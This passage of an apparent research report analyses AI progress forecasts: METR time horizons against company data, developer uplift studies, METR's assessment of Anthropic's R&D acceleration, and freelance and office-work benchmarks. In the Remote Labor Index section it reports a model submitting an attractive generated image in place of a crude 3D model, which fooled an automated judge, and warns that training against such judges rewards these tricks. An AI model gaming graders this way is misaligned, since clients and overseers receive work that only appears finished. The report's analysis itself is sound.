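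OpenAI warned that researchers may have assigned different work to agents in October than in March, so the rise in success rates doesn't measure the change in ability alone. Such a difference could make the agents' improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

A shift towards easier kinds of work would make agents look better than they are. In January, most of what OpenAI's agents produced was research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown noticeably. Suppose, for example, that agents only ever monitored training runs or wrote serving code, and that monitoring made up 10% of the tasks. With the success rates above, agents would succeed on 30% of tasks overall. If monitoring grew to 30%, the overall rate would rise to 41% without any change in the agents.

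But people also hand over harder work once they trust a tool. OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. The October tasks in the two-to-four-hour band may therefore include harder ones that a researcher in March would have done themselves. If so, the agents improved by more than the success rates show. Researchers may also interrupt an agent that would have recovered by itself, because correcting it takes little time.

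Rerunning a fixed sample of past tasks with each new model could separate agents' ability from researchers' choices about what to delegate, but it would still miss the work researchers don't delegate at all. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August, so the success rates are evidence about AC but very little evidence about whether agents could choose a research direction.

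### Naam's case that the gap is large and widening

Naam estimates models' METR horizons from their ECI scores and compares them with the length of task on which agents reach 80% success inside OpenAI and Google. For the models in use at each company, the estimated METR horizon is 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. He attributes the gap to benchmark design, because tests that a machine can score favour clearly defined tasks over the messier work of a real job.

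Comparison with the forecasts in *AI 2027* gives even larger ratios, 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. These combine two separate errors, because the scenario's horizon curve was already above METR's measurements by the end of 2025. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore more useful for judging horizon extrapolation.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. He estimates that the best model available on 1 September had a METR horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI, compared with the 16 minutes that the rough fit above gave for OpenAI.

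The ratios of 33 and 133 use different benchmark models, so the step from one to the other doesn't measure how fast the gap is growing. The smaller ratio compares each company's agents with the estimated benchmark horizon of the same model, while the larger one uses the best model from any company. If both start from the same 12 minutes, the OpenAI model's estimated METR horizon was about 6.6 hours, and the fourfold difference between the ratios comes from switching models. Evidence that the gap is widening has to come from the growth rates. On the rough fit, the gap at 50% success grew by a factor of about 1.5 between March and October, if METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months over that time.

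A 12-minute horizon is also hard to measure precisely. Fithian found that agents' success rates on METR's tasks barely change across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of real research tasks. If it is, a shift of a few percentage points in an agent's success rate could move its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 2, and Naam's ratio of 33 could be anything from about 13 to 200.

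METR writes in the notes to its chart that it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A factor of 33, or about one and a half orders of magnitude, is consistent with that. It is a problem for forecasters who read METR's hours as hours of research work in general.

### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam takes up three criticisms. The first is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. METR's November reading of 27 hours at 50% success allows a check that avoids the ECI. Horizons at 50% success are usually four to six times as long as those at 80%, which would put today's best 80% horizon at roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a flatter curve, with a first 80% reading of about one hour against 14.5 hours at 50%. If today's best model has a curve like that, its 80% horizon is just under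 two hours, only about nine times OpenAI's figure.

So there is a gap with or without the ECI, though its size depends on the ECI. The 26.7-hour estimate in particular looks too high. Naam compares it with 80% horizons, and an 80% horizon of that length would normally go with a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore overstate the gap, unless the November tasks are much harder for AI than their length suggests.

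The second criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, in which case data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a trial Epoch AI published in November, lends this some support. On tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have roughly the same ECI score. This also strengthens the first criticism, because forecasters can't use the ECI to predict which of two models with the same score will do better at real work.

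Only comparable data from inside Anthropic could show whether a lead of that size would close much of a 33-fold gap. METR examined internal evidence there for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Naam complains about this, and as long as Anthropic withholds the data, outsiders can't rule out that the lead would close much of the gap. Google's account is closer to OpenAI's. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that some components of AI research are being automated but that humans remain involved.

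The third criticism is that some real tasks are impossible, which affects ratios at 80% success most. METR mostly bases a task's length on how long people took to complete it, so nearly all its tasks are known to be possible. Researchers, however, sometimes ask agents to reproduce bugs that turn out not to exist, or to implement ideas that can't work. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at most 80% of the time, and any weakness would push an agent's 80% horizon towards zero.

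If that assumption held for OpenAI's October figures and a fifth of the tasks in both bands were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the possible longer ones. The fitted 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The one-fifth share is invented, and OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes may already have removed some impossible tasks. A classifier that mistook some successes for failures would have the same effect as impossible tasks. For these reasons, the twelvefold gap at 50% success is a safer basis for a forecast than the 33-fold gap at 80%.

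### How a gap changes the date

Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every D months and is always k times the horizon on real work. Agents can then handle real tasks of length L only when the benchmark horizon reaches k × L, rather than L. That takes log₂(k) more doublings, which delays the date by D × log₂(k) months, whatever L is.

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
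|---|---|---|---|
| 12× (rough fit to OpenAI's data, 50% success) | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 33× (Naam, OpenAI, 80% success) | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 41× (Naam, Google, 80% success) | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 133× (Naam, OpenAI against the best model, 80% success) | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, so even large disagreements about the gap's size change the delay less than one might expect. Moving from 12× to 33× adds about five months to the delay at the fast rate. A constant gap of this kind pushes a fast forecast back by one or two years, but the forecast still predicts fast progress.

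A widening gap is more serious. If k doubles every G months, the horizon on real work grows by 1/D − 1/G doublings a month. If D is METR's 3.6 months and the horizon on real work doubles every five months, as in OpenAI's data, G is about 13 months. The delay then grows with task length, as the next table shows. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, it gives the dates when agents would succeed half the time, unassisted, on delegated tasks of each length.

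| Task length | Benchmark tasks, 3.6-month doubling | Real work, constant gap | Real work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | January 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| Work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | autumn 2028 | September 2029 | November 2030 |

The widening adds about six months to the delay from the constant gap for a work week, and 14 months for a work year. The five-month doubling time is based on two readings seven months apart, and delegation changed by an unknown amount between them. The last column therefore shows how sensitive the dates are and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

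A forecast may already account for the gap. Someone who thinks AC needs agents capable of month-long projects in a real company, and therefore requires a one-year horizon on METR's tasks, has allowed for a twelvefold gap, since a work year is 12 times as long as a work month. Adding another 13 months to that forecast would count the gap twice. The company data are most useful to people who have set a short requirement, such as a week or a month, without considering whose hours they meant.

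AC doesn't require unassisted success either. It depends on what a company would give up to keep its coding AI. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI asked its researchers a similar hypothetical question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. Those are opinions about a team, and AC would mean giving up all of a company's software engineers. But that is a lot to give up for agents that finish fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks alone. An agent that needs occasional help can still be very valuable, so a low unassisted success rate is weaker evidence against an early AC than Naam's ratios suggest.

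### Judgement and quality

OpenAI's classifier labels whether a task succeeded but doesn't measure how good the result was. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would not merge, or accept into the project, much of the agent-written code that had passed automated tests. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, or solve the problem in a way that the project's developers don't want.

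A stricter standard like this can shorten a horizon a lot. If an agent's curve has a β of 1 and reviewers reject a quarter of its passing solutions at every task length, two thirds of its attempts must pass the tests for half to be acceptable. The agent reaches that pass rate at half its original horizon. If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions, the agent could not reach 50% acceptance at any length. In practice a reviewer can ask for changes, so a rejection often leads to an extra round of work rather than the loss of the whole task. This is another reason human intervention matters so much in the company data.

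Similar doubts apply to tests of research ability. METR (2026) noted in July that most AI research benchmarks either have no human baseline or give only a human score after 8 or 40 hours of work. The problems also often differ from those at the frontier of research. An agent might do well on textbook problems and still be unable to improve a training algorithm that experts have already heavily optimised.

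METR's November update included tasks without a clear automatic score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's own researchers judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on the tasks that are hard to score.

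A result of zero useful evaluations is evidence about current models but is nearly useless for extrapolation. Without any successes, METR can't estimate a time horizon or a doubling time, and the models could be one generation away from useful work or ten. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

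Epoch AI's trial gives a more detailed picture because its staff graded the work by hand. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although average scores reached 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. Even when a model averages 82%, a person may still have to redo the most important part of the work.

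The models in the trial also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be tolerable for AC, since tests catch many coding errors and engineers can review the rest. SAR is more demanding, because a company that relied on AI alone for research would need the AI to recognise which of its own results are good.

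## How much faster do AI tools make developers and laboratories?

An agent that needs help with most long tasks may still save its user a lot of time. This effect is usually called uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up people's work. At 2x, the same work takes half as long. AC depends on how much a company would lose without its coding AI, so uplift is more direct evidence about it than a time horizon is, but uplift is harder to measure. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to a more than tenfold speedup, mostly because people counted different things.

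### METR's trials

Earlier randomised trials had found that AI sped developers up on isolated tasks, but METR's first trial, on developers' own projects, found a slowdown. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84x.

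Those tools are long out of date, but the trial still matters for interpreting the horizon chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon of any model at the time, about an hour, yet it slowed down people who knew their code well.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% (a 1.2x uplift) for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% (1.04x) for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

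METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9x. If the developer holds back the 20-hour task, the measured uplift is 1.0x.

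Running several agents at once also distorts the timings. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking an agent, and does something else during the 50 minutes it works, the task has taken ten minutes of the developer's time. Logging the full hour would overstate that time sixfold. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some of the people who would be slowed most by working without AI.

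It is unclear how much these problems matter. METR believes they affected a minority of developers and tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving. Developers were right to expect a larger gain on those tasks, but it was still modest. The real average could have been near 2x only if the missing tasks were very different from the ones METR observed.

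### What people say about their own uplift

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's judgement, which was off by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced with AI, the medians were only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording.

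AI can speed up tasks by more than it increases the value of the work, because it changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days. If the project hardly needs a dashboard, most of that speed-up is worth little.

On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. The longest measured task horizon grew about twelvefold between March 2025 and March 2026, so each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a rise of roughly 13% in reported uplift.

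These numbers may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudged this in the past, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could look at the resulting work in two of those cases, and it was confident that both respondents had overstated the value.

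Staff surveys at Anthropic have similar problems and, until recently, had very small samples. Fewer than 20 people answered the ones for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, read literally, this means Anthropic would do just as well with no AI if its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. It considers that equivalence very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

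### More code than finished software

Company records avoid both refusals and faulty memories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The paper uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to compare how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

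The company got close to its target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 2x after roughly nine months. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was 1.5x. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting up their work. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

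Gains were much larger in newer code than in old code, where there were barely any. This helps reconcile the study with METR's first trial, in which everyone worked on mature projects.

Meanwhile the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. There is no sign yet that quality fell, though some kinds of damage could take years to show.

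Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, through to releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. With autonomous agents, however, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%. In *real artists still ship* (2026), a developer recognised this pattern, saying they were coding faster than ever but not clearly shipping more.

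The drop is even steeper when measured from lines of code. For the middle generation of tools, Quartz (2026) reports increases of 741% in lines written, 65% in code submitted for review and 20% in releases.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, explains how so much extra code can produce so little extra software. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

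S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up half the time spent on a job and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8x. Even instant coding would only speed it up by 2x, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before.

We can also use the formula to estimate coding's share of the work. If we treat the rise in commits as a 2.8x speed-up in coding and the rise in releases as a 1.3x speed-up of the whole job, coding made up about 36% of the work, and instant coding would raise releases to at most 1.6 times their original level. Commits are only a rough measure of speed, but Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

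The 1.6x cap lasts only as long as people do the remaining work at the old speed. At He's company, machines took over much of the reviewing within months. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises firms to look for the stages where people spend too much time and use AI there. A forecaster who treats the cap as permanent assumes that AI will never get good at anything but coding.

Releasing more software doesn't necessarily create more value. Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

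This makes code volume a poor guide to research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone gave its researchers an uplift of more than 2x, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. In the GitHub data, lines of code also rose about eightfold with interactive agents, while releases rose by a fifth. A laboratory is not a typical software project, and its researchers may need code more than anything else, but Kwa's estimate depends mostly on the assumption about the quality of each line.

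### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Doubling the output of a laboratory's staff might not double its rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a laboratory's overall rate of AI progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough attempt to estimate it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

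METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's benchmark index, the AECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

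When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon.

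Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, as METR says that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

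Much can depend on a small difference near 2x. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

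### How much uplift would a doubling require?

If AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the staff by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through more training computation and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall growth rate. They would need to improve three times as fast if they normally account for half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds.

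Better algorithms require researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, using a standard model in which the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computation. If experiments get no extra computation, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

The table applies these steps to METR's range of results, assuming that AI caused 80% of the increase above the old rate and that algorithms normally provide half to two thirds of growth.

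| Growth in AECI relative to the old rate | AI-attributable acceleration | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Staff uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.1x | 1.1–1.2x | about 1.3x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.3x | 1.5–1.6x | 2.2–2.7x |
| 1.9x (Anthropic's models) | 1.7x | 2.1–2.4x | 4–6x |
| 2.8x (top of the 95% interval) | 2.4x | 3.2–3.9x | 10–15x |

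Cotra's own estimate is about 10x, partly because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x from internal models.

The row for all developers' models requires an uplift a little above what METR's survey respondents reported in the spring, and the row for Anthropic alone requires two or three times as much. Anthropic's uplift could be higher than the survey's because its staff have better models and more computing power than almost anyone else, and because months have passed since the survey. But no careful measurement of people at work has found an uplift of 4x, so either Anthropic's staff are exceptional or AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed.

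Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that labour increased without a matching acceleration in computing power, and progress still roughly doubled. If METR is right about the cause, this rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless when computing power doesn't keep up, though computing power could still become a bottleneck at a higher level of uplift.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

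Anthropic may have been late to a change that other companies had already made. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts that now includes a response to the assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) favours this explanation. Frontier scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were too weak then. Frontier scores are not now rising four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if reasoning training and AI assistance had each doubled the pace.

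This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% refers to what is sustaining the pace now. Its reasons for that distinction are redacted, so readers have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

The acceleration may also have been partly a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old rate, fits the points quite well, and better than a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone was a defensible reading of the public models' scores but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

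dprkay also notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment brought up hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Another preferred an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, observes from OpenAI's own records that code per person there has risen about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If AI had doubled progress at Anthropic, one would expect a larger effect at OpenAI, whose agents are not far behind. This is some evidence against a doubling, but computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and researchers with better tools might run the same number of better experiments.

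The fast pace has continued in newer data. On 4 December, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an internal Anthropic model had an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best public model. A commenter judged this to be on the recent trend. That makes it less likely that the fast pace reflects a one-off jump, but a late switch to reasoning training could produce the same trend.

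### Does faster research confirm the horizon trend?

If a steady rise in AECI corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, as dprkay assumes, then horizons should double 1.9 times as often when the AECI rises 1.9 times as fast. That would shorten the four-month doubling time of early 2025 to 2.1 months for Anthropic's models, or to 2.9 months using the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months, only slightly faster than before. Their estimate covers public models and new tasks, and the uncertainty is large enough that both results can be right. But the AECI and the horizon series provide little support for each other's exact growth rates, and both come from benchmarks of well-specified tasks.

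Workplace evidence suggests that uplift lags behind growth in task horizons. A study by He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three successive model generations, even though the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12 between the last two. The study could have missed a difference, because its records don't show which model each developer used. It did find that developers gained more the longer they had been using AI. A forecaster who infers uplift from a new horizon should therefore allow months for a typical company to learn and reorganise before it benefits.

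Leading laboratories may get a larger speedup from AI tools. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, and the estimates cover reproducing a finished change, not deciding what to change.

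For AC, uplift is the more relevant measure, but the trials are too old and the surveys too unreliable to show how close AI companies are to it. For SAR and TED-AI, acceleration caused by AI matters because it affects how fast the remaining progress happens. A horizon extrapolation with a fixed doubling time leaves out any further acceleration. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of one work year is about 22 months away. If AI assistance soon raised the pace by another factor of 1.4, it would be about 16 months away. If the recent acceleration came from a change in training that can't happen twice, 22 months could be too short an estimate.

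## Does the trend hold for work other than software?

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, but many forecasts are about research, office work or the whole economy. Horizons in those fields may be shorter and may grow more slowly. For forecasts of distant dates, the growth rate matters far more than the current gap. If a field's horizon is 50 times shorter than software's but doubles every 3.6 months, as software's does, the field is 20 months behind. If it doubles every 20 months, a hundredfold increase takes 11 years, compared with two years in software.

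### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons in other fields from nine existing benchmarks. Some benchmarks had published results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, so METR could fit its usual curve. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It treated self-driving separately, using data on Tesla's driving software.

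| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's software | not comparable | about 20 months |
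| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful horizon | none |

Software was therefore not an outlier among tests of reasoning, and computer use seemed to be following the same trend about two years behind. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The comparison covers a narrow range of work, though. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Benchmarks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build them in fields where they expect progress soon. Several of the task lengths are estimates. For the mathematics contest, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question, drawing partly on his experience of taking the exam four times.

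METR's comparison ends with models from mid-2025. If computer-use horizons had kept doubling every four months, they would have grown sixteenfold by November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test, and other leading models score around 80% or more. Percentages from a different version can't be plotted on METR's chart, but these suggest that progress in computer use has not stalled.

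### Why checkable work may have sped up more

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis of acceleration covers four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and tested how well each one predicted later results, mainly from the next six months. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

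The measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning. A client's opinion of an advertisement is much slower and more expensive to collect. Some results also take a long time to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

WeirdML complicates this explanation, because a computer can score it too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on such conditions. If so, progress speeds up where companies choose to train, and checkability matters only because it makes a task attractive to train on. Progress in other fields could then speed up once companies find ways to build training tasks for them. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from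 before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change in pace.

Anyone who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to office work assumes that the speed-up also occurred there. Epoch AI's data can't show whether it did. Benchmarks made from paid work are better evidence.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Its 240 projects come from Upwork and include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

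*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%. The July scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from Anthropic.

| Published | Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
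| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

By a rough comparison of the odds of success, AI agents improved faster at freelance work than at software. The best agent's odds on the RLI's freelance projects rose about 27-fold in 13 months. On METR's tasks, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months raises the odds on any given task about ninefold over the same period, if success falls with task length at the usual rate.

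That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Without Fable 5.2, the best score is 21.3% and the odds rose about elevenfold, which is close to the software rate. The starting score is also uncertain, because 2.5% of 240 projects is only six. The testers also improved the conditions over time. The original agents could spend at most $30 on each project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each result until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Some of the early growth therefore came from better use of the models. Still, the scores don't support the idea that AI is improving only at work a computer can check.

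The same tests show why such work is hard to train on. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to match people's overall verdict on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file will miss this. Reinforcement learning with such a judge would probably reward more tricks of this kind. However, the judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

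*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more conventional office work, with tasks from 44 well-paid occupations in nine sectors of the economy. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. According to Epoch AI, there are 1,320 tasks, and the results include documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field ranks the model's result against a professional's without knowing which is which.

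The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, and scores models with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest scores with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are practically level. These ratings compare models with one another and don't measure how often a model's work is as good as a professional's.

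High scores on either benchmark would not mean that AI could take over the occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect the scores to rise along with practical usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The RLI also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge. In a real job, much of the difficulty may be finding out what the client wants.

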